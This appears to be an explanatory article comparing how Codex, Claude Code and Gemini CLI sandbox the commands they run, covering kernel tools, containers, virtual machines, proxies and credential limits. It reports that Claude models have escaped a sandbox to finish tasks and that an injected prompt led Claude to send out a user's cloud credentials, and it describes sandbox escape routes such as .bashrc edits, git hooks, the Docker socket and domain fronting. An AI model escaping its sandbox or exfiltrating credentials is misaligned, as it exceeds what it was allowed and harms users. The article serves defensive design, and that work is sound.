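# How Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI Sandbox the Commands They Run

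## Why coding agents need a sandbox, and what operating systems offer

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that can run directly on a developer's computer. A sandbox limits what a program, and every process it starts, can access. Coding agents need one because a language model chooses the commands, and much of the text that influences its choices comes from strangers.

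### From the model's request to a running process

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between them in general-purpose assistants, and coding agents work the same way at this level. The harness sends the model a list of messages, starting with standing instructions and the user's request. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses the reply, executes the tool, adds the output to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

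Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". The model might first ask to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts whatever script the project's configuration names. The operating system gives all of these processes the developer's permissions, because it assigns permissions by user account and doesn't track whether a person or a model chose the command. Without a sandbox, nothing prevents `npm test` from reading the developer's SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines) and sending them to any server on the internet, although it almost certainly won't.

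Suppose the model first opens the project's README to learn how the tests work, and somebody has added a line saying that the tests only pass after you download and run a certain setup script. That line joins the same list of messages as the developer's request, and the model may act on either. If its next reply is a request to fetch and run the script, the harness will do so just as it would have run `npm test`. In this attack, called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also uses a README as its example. Such a file can reach the model even if the developer hasn't downloaded a project. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described how a GitHub connector that has passed every malware check can still load a poisoned README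 into the model's context.

Training helps a good deal. On a benchmark of such attacks from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reported that a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%. The second figure matters more for agents that read public web pages all day, because trying again takes an attacker little effort.

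User error and model error can also cause harm, without any poisoned file. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, which the employee did. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A single prompt doesn't give a general failure rate, but the reason for the result is general. The instruction really did come from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Models also make mistakes of their own, such as misreading a situation and deleting the wrong thing. They can also be too resourceful, and Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

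### Approval prompts, and why they weakened

The first defence was the approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before it happens. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for harmless commands such as `echo`. The scheme relied on the user being a developer who could look at a shell command and tell what it would do.

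According to Anthropic, approval fatigue set in within weeks, and users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. On its own, this doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are fine and an attentive user would approve most of them too. But a rare bad request is easy to miss when it comes after many good ones and looks much like them. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which only works if they notice it in time.

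Even a developer who reads every approval prompt carefully may not learn much about what a command will do. The prompt might show `npm test`, for example, but not the script that npm will run.

A sandbox lets the user set limits in advance and then leave the agent to work within them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains Codex's design the same way, saying that users get fewer interruptions for low-risk commands and can rely on enforced limits instead of trusting the agent's intentions. The user still gets a prompt when the agent needs to go beyond those limits.

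Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the launch announcement, reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A sandbox with looser limits would reduce prompts even further, because the agent would run into the boundary less often. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the figure doesn't measure that either.

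### Why files and network both need limits

Anthropic's main design argument is that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an attacker can use either one to get around a limit on the other.

Without a network limit, a sandboxed agent still can't damage anything outside the workspace, the project directory it is meant to work in. But it can usually read files outside the workspace, so a compromised agent could send the user's SSH keys to somebody else, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation.

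If the sandbox blocks the network but leaves files unrestricted, a malicious command can't send anything out directly, but it can add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next terminal the developer opens will run that line outside the sandbox, with full network access. Anthropic's current documentation warns about this route, and also about programs on the shell's search path and Claude Code's own settings file, which a command could rewrite to widen its access on the next run.

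The argument seems right, but some attacks remain possible even with both limits. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with a writable project directory can alter the project's code, which the developer may later run without a sandbox. Anthropic's own claims have become more careful and much easier to defend. In 2025 it told users that, even after a successful prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". By late 2026 it was saying that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

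### Limits that the kernel enforces

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses. This makes the kernel a good place to limit what programs can do. Anthropic explains that approval rules check the text of a command before it runs, whereas the operating system restricts the running process, regardless of what the model chose or what the command does.

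On macOS the tool is Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. A program named `sandbox-exec` starts a command under a written profile. In their *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, kerrnel and rsesek, two developers of the Chromium browser, give a short example:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath (param "USER_HOME_DIR")))
```

The second line refuses everything, and the third lets the program read files anywhere under the user's home directory. Further rules can allow particular system services, program launches or network connections. The command still runs on the Mac's own kernel. According to Apple's *SANDBOX(7)*, Seatbelt generally checks a resource when a process acquires it, so a file already open for writing stays writable.

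Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* marks `sandbox-exec`, the program that runs commands under Seatbelt, as deprecated. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, Apple support engineer Quinn "The Eskimo!" told a developer that Apple doesn't support custom sandbox profiles and has never publicly documented their format. Chromium and coding agents rely on the format anyway, though Apple hasn't promised to keep it stable.

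Linux has no single equivalent, so harnesses assemble a sandbox from parts. The most visible part is bubblewrap, which starts a program inside its own namespaces. A namespace is a private version of some system resource, such as the tree of files or the list of processes. Bubblewrap begins with an empty file tree, and the harness adds directories one at a time, read-only or writable. If the harness also requests a new network namespace, the program gets a network with nothing else on it. The host's kernel still handles all the program's system calls. Bubblewrap's developers state plainly that it isn't a finished sandbox and that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the harness passes, so you can infer very little about a product's safety from the fact that it uses bubblewrap.

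A process uses Landlock to give up some of its own access rights, leaving the file tree unchanged. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules for directories and network ports, and newer rules for special administrative privileges and the use of namespaces. The process can later add restrictions but never remove them. Here too, it stays on the host's kernel. Landlock can't filter by site, so a rule can open port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses, but can't open it for github.com alone. Landlock gained control of TCP connections, and later of UDP, only in successive versions, and Salaün recommends that programs skip whatever the running kernel doesn't support. The same program can therefore enforce fewer restrictions on an older kernel without failing.

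The last of the Linux parts, seccomp, filters system calls. A process installs a small program that inspects each call's number and arguments, and the kernel then allows the call, refuses it or kills the process. The filter can't follow pointers, and a program opening a file passes the path as a pointer. So seccomp can forbid a whole type of call, but it can't let a program open a source file while blocking it from opening an SSH key. It works well for keeping a program away from parts of the host's kernel that the program doesn't need and that may contain bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as one component among several.

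None of these Linux components filters connections by domain name. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from reaching the network directly and lets them connect only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each hostname against a domain allowlist, a list of the internet hosts the commands may contact.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container combines much of the above. It is a set of processes with its own file system, process list and network, isolated by Linux namespaces and usually restricted by a seccomp filter. It can hold the whole agent as well as the commands, and the person who sets it up decides which host directories appear inside and whether there is any network. But a container shares the host's kernel, so hostile code inside it may be able to break out to the host if the kernel has an exploitable bug.

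gVisor puts a second layer in between. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them in an ordinary program, without involving the real kernel. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and even then gets only limited access to the host's kernel underneath. The price is speed. Anthropic puts the overhead at about zero for pure computation and a factor of two for simple system calls, but up to 10–200 times for work that opens and closes a great many files. Unfortunately, installing packages and searching a large codebase are that sort of work.

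A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host, so a bug in the virtual machine's kernel doesn't directly expose the host's. An agent inside can reach only the folders and network connections that the host makes available. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a stripped-down hypervisor, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines as equally strong when set up correctly, but cautions that a virtual machine's isolation depends on the quality of its hypervisor and simulated devices.

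An ordinary developer should probably worry less about a shared kernel than about the sandbox's settings. When Anthropic reviewed its own products, it found that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, while the software it had written around them had failed. One company's experience is limited evidence, and a service that runs strangers' code side by side has more reason to want separate kernels. Still, Anthropic's experience suggests checking first what a sandbox lets through.

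### What child processes inherit

The `npm test` command from earlier starts a chain of further processes, and a limit on the first would be useless if it didn't also apply to the rest. All the kernel tools therefore extend their limits to child processes. On macOS, a new process inherits its parent's Seatbelt profile. Landlock rules apply to every descendant of the process that adopted them. Seccomp filters pass to child processes and, according to *seccomp(2)* in the Linux man-pages, stay in force when a process loads a different program. Bubblewrap's namespaces also enclose whatever the command starts, as do containers and virtual machines. This is why OpenAI can say that git, package managers and test runners all run under the same limits as the Codex command that launched them.

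Only child processes inherit the sandbox, though, and a sandboxed process can also ask a service already running outside the sandbox to do work for it. *How are child processes sandboxed?*, a post on Apple's forum, reports that a script started by a sandboxed app was sandboxed as expected, but another application that the app launched through the macOS `open` command was not. Linux has similar routes. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, takes commands through a socket, a file-like channel between processes. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to that socket effectively has access to the whole host, because it can tell Docker what to do.

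## Choosing where the agent's commands run

An agent's commands can run directly on the developer's system with limits enforced by the kernel, in a container or virtual machine on the same computer, or on a server that the vendor manages. Moving the commands further from the developer's system protects more of the developer's files, but somebody must set up again any tools, logins and local services that the work depends on.

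### Directly on the developer's system

OpenAI built Codex's local sandbox to let the agent run commands in the user's existing environment, within file and network limits that the user controls. In *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, an OpenAI engineering post, Bolin (2026) explains that running commands on the user's computer is among the things Codex does most often. Bolin describes the sandbox as one of several layers, with the model's training underneath.

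Codex sandboxes each command separately, and OpenAI says that every command runs under limits from the start. On macOS, the harness generates a Seatbelt profile for each command and passes it to `sandbox-exec` as text. A Codex guide hosted by Mintlify lists what goes into the profile: the sandbox mode, the directories the command may write to, protected paths inside them such as `.git` and `.codex`, and the network setting. For example, when Codex runs `npm test` with its ordinary settings, the profile allows writing to the project and to temporary directories, keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only, and blocks the network.

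A profile that also limits reading can break ordinary tools, since even a simple program loads libraries from system folders. To help these tools run, Codex can add a selected set of macOS permissions instead of allowing access to the whole `/System` directory, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Codex has used Seatbelt on macOS since its launch in April 2025, when the developer Simon Willison (2025) looked for the sandbox and found `sandbox-exec`. On Linux, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Codex used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block the system calls that programs use to reach the network. In 2026, version 0.115 moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap and kept seccomp. One likely reason is that Landlock rules only grant access, so a rule that makes a project writable makes its `.git` directory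 writable too, whereas bubblewrap can put a read-only directory inside a writable one.

OpenAI's documentation no longer describes Landlock as enforcing the limits. `codex sandbox landlock` remains as an alias for a command that lets users test the Linux sandbox. If Codex can't find bubblewrap, it uses a bundled helper, which OpenAI says works only where the kernel lets ordinary users create namespaces. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party reading of the source code from early 2026, still lists Landlock as a "legacy" backup for systems without bubblewrap. It adds that on kernels too old for Landlock, this backup lets the agent run with reduced isolation and no error. Anyone assessing a Linux installation should check that bubblewrap works and not rely on Landlock.

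A simplified bubblewrap launch for `npm test` looks like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --bind ~/project ~/project \
      --ro-bind ~/project/.git ~/project/.git \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      npm test
```

Bubblewrap builds the file tree by applying the options in order. `--ro-bind / /` gives the command read-only access to the host's entire file tree. `--dev` and `--proc` replace two special directories with fresh ones, so the command gets only basic devices and its own process list. `--bind` mounts the real project directory on top as writable, so changes there reach the developer's disk, and the `--ro-bind` line for `.git` makes that directory read-only again. With `--unshare-pid`, the command can't see or stop processes outside the sandbox, and `--unshare-net` cuts it off from the network.

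OpenOxide describes a two-stage launch in which bubblewrap creates the namespaces and Codex then adds the seccomp filter. An ordinary process must permanently give up the ability to gain new privileges before it can install a filter. Bubblewrap has to finish first because, on some systems, it is installed as a program that needs extra privileges to create namespaces.

On Linux, the most likely problem is getting permission to create namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 may block this until the user loads an extra profile for AppArmor, a Linux security system that restricts particular programs. Ubuntu 25.04 includes the profile. OpenAI prefers loading the profile to turning off the restriction for the whole computer. Codex shows a warning at startup if it can't create the namespace.

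Claude Code's built-in sandbox also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but it covers only the shell commands that Claude runs. Anthropic notes that three other things still run directly on the host: the built-in file tools, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools or data). Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

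Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package, released in 2025, closes this gap by wrapping the entire Claude Code process in the same kind of sandbox. It can also wrap a single MCP server, as can Codex's `codex sandbox` command. Anthropic open-sourced the package so that outsiders could audit the boundary, but still calls it a beta research preview.

The runtime takes more setup. By default it blocks the network and nearly all writes, so the user must first allow the project directory, a temporary directory, Claude Code's own configuration files and the address of the model provider. A session that can write to the configuration files may be able to add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox at the next launch, so Anthropic tells users to block the paths that would allow this.

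The runtime also blocks some dangerous writes by default, including writes to shell startup files and to `.git/hooks`, which holds scripts that git runs automatically. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the blocked paths only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect those paths in a repository that the agent clones mid-session. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

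### In a local container

Codex's Linux sandbox normally lets commands read the whole disk but restricts writing. A container doesn't include the developer's files unless somebody mounts them, so it is much easier to tell what the agent can read.

Gemini CLI can start such a container itself. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, as of August 2026, the user chooses Docker or Podman (a similar program) through a flag, an environment variable or a settings file. Gemini CLI then mounts the current project inside the container at the same absolute path as on the host (for example, `/Users/you/project`). Edits there change the real files. Google says the container has no access to other local files by default. The user can mount more files through the `SANDBOX_MOUNTS` variable, and these are read-only unless the user requests write access.

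The container lacks the rest of the developer's setup. It starts from an image, which is a packaged file system. Google supplies a default image, but a project that needs other tools needs its own. Graphical programs may not work. Google describes the running overhead as minimal once the image exists.

On Linux, the user can have Docker run the same container under gVisor by installing gVisor and explicitly selecting `runsc`, the name of its program. Google calls this the strongest isolation that Gemini CLI offers, but work that opens many files runs more slowly, as is usual with gVisor. Gemini CLI also has experimental support for LXC, whose containers run a complete Linux system with its background services. Some packaging tools, such as Snapcraft, need such a system. The user must create and start the LXC container beforehand.

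Mac users can choose Seatbelt instead of a container. Google has also added tool-level sandboxing, which isolates individual actions, such as running a shell command or writing a file, but not the interface or settings loading. Codex takes a similar approach.

A developer who already runs Gemini CLI inside a Docker container may want it to sandbox its commands as well. Google's instructions for this case have the developer share the host's Docker socket, so that Gemini CLI can start a second container alongside the first. A container gives the host very little protection from a program that can reach this socket, so Gemini CLI itself is not well confined, though the commands in the second container may still be.

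OpenAI and Anthropic both publish example dev containers, containers that a code editor manages with the project mounted inside. Both examples include a firewall that allows only listed destinations. Anthropic says a setup like this can support unattended runs without approval prompts. But OpenAI recommends the arrangement only for trusted repositories, because if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything in there, including the Codex login.

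Keeping both layers would be better, but a container's settings may block the system calls that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access.

### In a virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it doesn't expect Cowork's users to read shell commands as developers can. Its example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders below it. Approval prompts do little for people who can't judge the commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on.

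Cowork's virtual machine runs its own Linux kernel on Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. On the host, it can access the folder the user selected and a `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could exempt a command from the sandbox. This gave it a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and where a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get a command run without it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop to the host and left only code execution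 in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem.

Anthropic thinks this change reduces security only minimally, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network the code can access. That seems reasonable for the code. But Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to connect to databases and other programs on the host. The virtual machine no longer restricts those servers, and Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs.

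Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the companies using it. Their security software monitors the processes on each computer, but it could detect only a single hypervisor process, not what ran inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a small virtual machine that gives developers similar separation when they run Claude Code on a Mac. The design treats the agent in the machine as an attacker with full privileges inside it. Typing `sclaude` boots a stripped-down Linux kernel, mounts the current folder and starts Claude Code. When Claude Code calls its model, a proxy on the host adds the login credentials to the request, so after the first login they aren't in the machine for an attacker to steal. The agent can request other files from the Mac, and the user approves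 or refuses the request outside the sandbox.

Prasakis gave up some protection for convenience. SideKernel automatically makes any network port that opens inside the machine available on the Mac, which helps when testing a website but also lets a malicious agent offer services there. Outbound access is either fully on or fully off, apart from an exception for Anthropic's address. Because the guest system is Linux, the agent can't test native Mac applications in it.

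SideKernel passed 19 of 23 capability tests, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, a free product that gives each agent a small virtual machine. Three other tools passed 12. The tests covered tasks such as sharing files and keeping installed packages, and a tool passed if it had a built-in way to do the task. Prasakis, who built SideKernel, also designed and ran the tests. The tests don't measure how hard SideKernel is to escape, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

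He didn't measure its speed or memory use either. The nearest evidence is from his survey, in which 4 of 33 current and former sandbox users complained of slowness, though they were describing sandboxes in general. Twice as many complained of having to set everything up from scratch, and just as many had trouble with networking.

In the same survey, 68 of the 80 respondents used coding agents, and 26 of those (38.2%) ran them in an isolation environment. Another 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. Prasakis recruited informally through his professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks the true share is probably much lower.

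The question may have missed some people who were already using a sandbox, though. Of the 35 who said they had never used an isolation environment, 7 gave as a reason that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Presumably some of those 7 had it running, so the survey better measures how many people had set up isolation beyond what their agent provides.

SideKernel runs the agent inside the sandbox, whereas Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, keeps the agent outside and runs only its commands inside. Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi runs on the Mac as usual and sends its commands to a separate Linux system that can access only the folders the user mounts. Willison argues that this stops the agent from altering itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. He also wants protection that doesn't depend on a model's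 judgement, particularly for cheaper models that are easier to fool.

Willison released three interchangeable prototypes. One emulates a PC inside an ordinary Node.js program, and the others use Apple's container software and Microsoft's Quicksand. All three block the network until the user allows particular hosts. An agent running outside the sandbox could still read the Mac's files through its own tools, so his instructions for Pi turn off its built-in tools.

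### On the vendor's servers

In a cloud session, commands run on the vendor's server, so a hostile command has no direct route to the developer's computer. The developer must give that server a copy of the project and whatever access the task needs. Anthropic points out that, with or without a sandbox, the model provider receives the prompts and the files the agent reads.

Until autumn 2026, Codex cloud ran each task in two phases in a container on OpenAI's servers. First, a setup script with full internet access installed the project's dependencies. The script could also use any secrets the user had configured, such as a password for a private package store. Codex then removed the secrets and started the agent, which had no internet access unless the user had enabled it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the reasons for blocking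 access by default. Removing the secrets before the agent started kept it from leaking them, unless the setup script had left a copy in a file.

The agent can't use the secret either, which is a problem if it has to query a private service halfway through a task and needs both a connection and a credential. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, which runs cloud development environments, it said it wanted agents to keep working beyond a single device or session, with access to the tools and systems they needed.

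OpenAI released a new Codex Cloud around the start of October 2026. The user now prepares an environment with the repositories, tools and access settings, then tests and publishes it. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), each new task starts from that published environment in its own isolated workspace, and an existing task keeps its saved files. The tasks appear to run in virtual machines now, since OpenAI's setup instructions refer to "cloud task VMs".

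Network access depends on the environment's settings. The user can choose a preset for package managers or list specific domains, and an organisation can set tighter limits. The agent used to work offline, so anyone who relied on that should check what their environment allows.

Credentials can now remain usable while the agent works, either as environment variables or as network secrets. Programs in the environment receive an environment variable's real value, so the agent can read it and could leak it. For a network secret, programs receive only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value in HTTPS requests to approved destinations. A stolen placeholder is useless to an attacker. But an attacker who controls the agent can still make it use the credential at the approved service, for instance to delete records, so the credential should have as few permissions as possible.

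Claude Code's cloud sessions have a similar design. Each runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, behind a proxy with a default domain allowlist. A separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for the repository. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes network secrets that a session can use without being able to read them.

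The new Codex Cloud can join a company's private network through Tailscale, whose software connects computers over the internet as if they shared one network. This lets the agent reach internal test servers and other tools that a cloud session would otherwise lack, but it also brings back some of the exposure that moving to the cloud had removed. Tailscale warns that, by default, Codex could reach nearly everything on the private network, and recommends labelling the Codex machines so that administrators can restrict their access.

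## Setting limits on files, network and credentials

Codex sandboxes local commands by default, but Claude Code and Gemini CLI do so only after the user turns the sandbox on. The table shows what a command on the developer's computer can access with the sandbox on and other settings at their defaults. The Codex column is based on *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, a post by OpenAI engineer Wiesen. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, and the Gemini CLI column on Google's sandboxing guide.

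| | Codex (May 2026) | Claude Code (December 2026) | Gemini CLI with Seatbelt on macOS (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | On | Off until the user enables it | Off until the user enables it |
| Commands can read | Files almost anywhere | Most of the computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` | Files almost anywhere |
| Commands can write | The workspace, except protected paths | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, except protected paths | The project directory |
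| Commands can contact | Nothing | Hosts the user has allowed, a list that starts empty | Any host |

In a folder without version control, Codex recommends a stricter read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

The Gemini CLI column describes `permissive-open`, the default among six Seatbelt profiles. Users can choose another with the `SEATBELT_PROFILE` variable. The first half of a profile's name sets the file limits. `permissive` profiles limit writing and `strict` ones limit reading too, but Google describes the `restrictive` ones only as having "strict restrictions". The second half sets network access, which `open` allows and `proxied` routes through a proxy. Google's guide also explains how to turn off the separate tool-level sandboxing, but not whether it is on by default.

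Gemini CLI stopped serving personal Google accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and anyone with a paid API key can still use it. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Google is directing individual users to Antigravity CLI.

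### A build script that tries three things

Suppose the agent runs `npm run build` with each tool's sandbox on and at its default settings. Somebody has changed the build script so that it also reads the cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials`, adds a command to the shell startup file `~/.bashrc`, and connects to `collector.example`, an unapproved host.

All three tools let the script read the credentials. Claude Code users can prevent this by listing the file under `filesystem.denyRead` or `credentials`. Codex users can deny access to the path in a permission profile. Gemini CLI users can choose a `strict` profile, or a container that doesn't include the file.

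All three stop the write to `.bashrc` because the file is outside the project. Adding the home directory to Codex's `writable_roots` or Claude Code's `filesystem.allowWrite` would allow the write. Starting Codex in the home directory with workspace writes allowed would probably allow it too, since the current directory becomes the workspace and `.bashrc` isn't on OpenAI's list of protected paths. Claude Code, however, protects shell startup files in the working directory. Gemini CLI's built-in profiles all restrict writing.

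The connection has a different result in each tool:

- **Codex** gives the script no network, so the connection fails. Setting `network_access = true` would let it through, unless the user also restricts destinations.
- **Claude Code** normally holds the connection and asks the user. Adding the host to `network.allowedDomains` skips the question, and `strictAllowlist` replaces it with a refusal. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most approval prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.
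- **Gemini CLI** allows the connection under `permissive-open`. A `proxied` profile would send it to a proxy that can refuse it.

So under Gemini CLI's default profile, the sandbox protects only the startup file, and the script can read the credentials and send them to a stranger. Under Codex and Claude Code, the script can read the credentials but can't send them directly. It could still print them, and the harness would then pass the output to the model provider with the rest of the conversation.

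This Claude Code configuration, saved in `~/.claude/settings.json`, blocks the read and allows connections to the npm package registry without a prompt:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.aws", "~/.ssh"] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
  }
}
```

For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, which are still in beta. A profile that blocks the same directories looks like this:

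```toml
default_permissions = "build"

[permissions.build]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.build.filesystem]
"~/.aws" = "deny"
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
```

Codex normally ignores this profile if any configuration file it loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, or if the user starts it with `--sandbox`. A developer could easily add the two `deny` lines, leave `sandbox_mode` set elsewhere and assume the credentials were safe. The developer can check whether the limits apply by having Codex try to read a harmless test file under a denied path.

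### Why commands read widely and write narrowly

Development tools read files from many places. On Windows, OpenAI moved sandboxed commands to a separate user account, which would have made many simple reads fail. The setup program therefore had to give that account access to the developer's profile folder, the Windows folder and several folders of installed programs and their data. Wiesen calls even this list best-effort, and users can add directories the list omits with the Codex command `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

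Blocking credential files by default would also break some ordinary work, such as using an SSH key to log in to a server with Git. Still, after the internal exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's Amazon credentials, Anthropic concluded that the defence had to come from network controls that block the upload and file limits that keep `~/.aws` out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox provides those network controls by default, but it blocks access to `~/.aws` only if the user sets that limit.

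A user can reverse the default and block nearly everything. In a Codex profile, `":root" = "deny"` blocks reads across the disk, and `":minimal" = "read"` restores access to the system paths that common tools need. In Claude Code, the user can deny the home directory and then allow `.` in the project's settings, where it means the project. In the user's own settings, `.` means `~/.claude`, so the same rule would leave the project unreadable.

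A Codex rule such as `"**/*.env" = "deny"` is meant to block access to `.env` files, which often hold passwords. But on Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may need to limit how many directory levels it searches. A matching file below that limit could stay readable.

Writes have tighter limits than reads because their effects outlast the sandbox. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run a changed startup file, build step or package manager hook outside the sandbox. The agent has to write somewhere, and its changes are easiest to review and undo in the workspace, at least if the workspace is under version control. For this reason, OpenAI recommends starting from a clean git state and committing often.

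Some files inside the workspace also need protection. A command that can write to `.git/hooks` could add a script that git would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer commits. A command could also give itself more access by changing the agent's settings, which can be stored in `.codex` and `.claude`.

Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents`. Since `git commit` writes to `.git`, Codex needs an exception to make a commit. Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so commits work normally. It protects more paths outside `.git` than Codex does, including the settings directories of two code editors, `.mcp.json`, and files that would make the project look like a bare repository (one whose git data sits at the top level instead of inside `.git`). Git would then read its configuration from the top level, outside the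 protected directory.

OpenAI's documentation describes `.codex` and `.agents` as protected when they exist as directories, so anyone testing Codex should check whether a command can create them in a project that has neither. On Linux, when a protected file is missing, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. If somebody kills the session before it cleans up, these empty files can remain and prevent Claude Code from saving settings. `git merge` and `git checkout` also fail when they need to replace a protected file.

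### How a proxy checks each host

In Claude Code, a permitted connection goes through these steps:

1. The operating system closes every direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code starts the proxy outside the sandbox and gives its address to the command in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`.
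3. A program such as npm reads the variable, connects to the proxy and asks for `registry.npmjs.org`.
4. The proxy checks that name against the allowed and denied domains. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address, and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own computer or certain other local addresses.
5. The proxy connects to the registry and relays the encrypted traffic, normally without decrypting it.

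Programs that ignore the proxy variables, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. This is inconvenient, but it prevents programs from bypassing the domain allowlist by ignoring the proxy.

Codex's equivalent depends on two settings. `network_access` controls whether commands have network access, and `network_proxy` limits where they can connect. Commands can connect anywhere if only `network_access` is on, and have no network access if only `network_proxy` is on. With both on, they can reach only destinations the user's rules allow, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. The pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` covers both.

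OpenAI gives Codex limited network access when its own developers use it, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). The example policy allows the company's own domains and Microsoft's login service, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Checking a hostname doesn't guarantee where traffic will go. In DNS rebinding, the domain's owner changes its address between the check and the connection, pointing it at a service on the developer's private network. OpenAI says Codex's address check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Domain fronting uses services that host many sites behind shared servers. The program gives the proxy an allowed name, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection, where the proxy can't see the request. To stop this, users can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

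### Advice and enforcement on Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen looked at three existing Windows tools and rejected them all.

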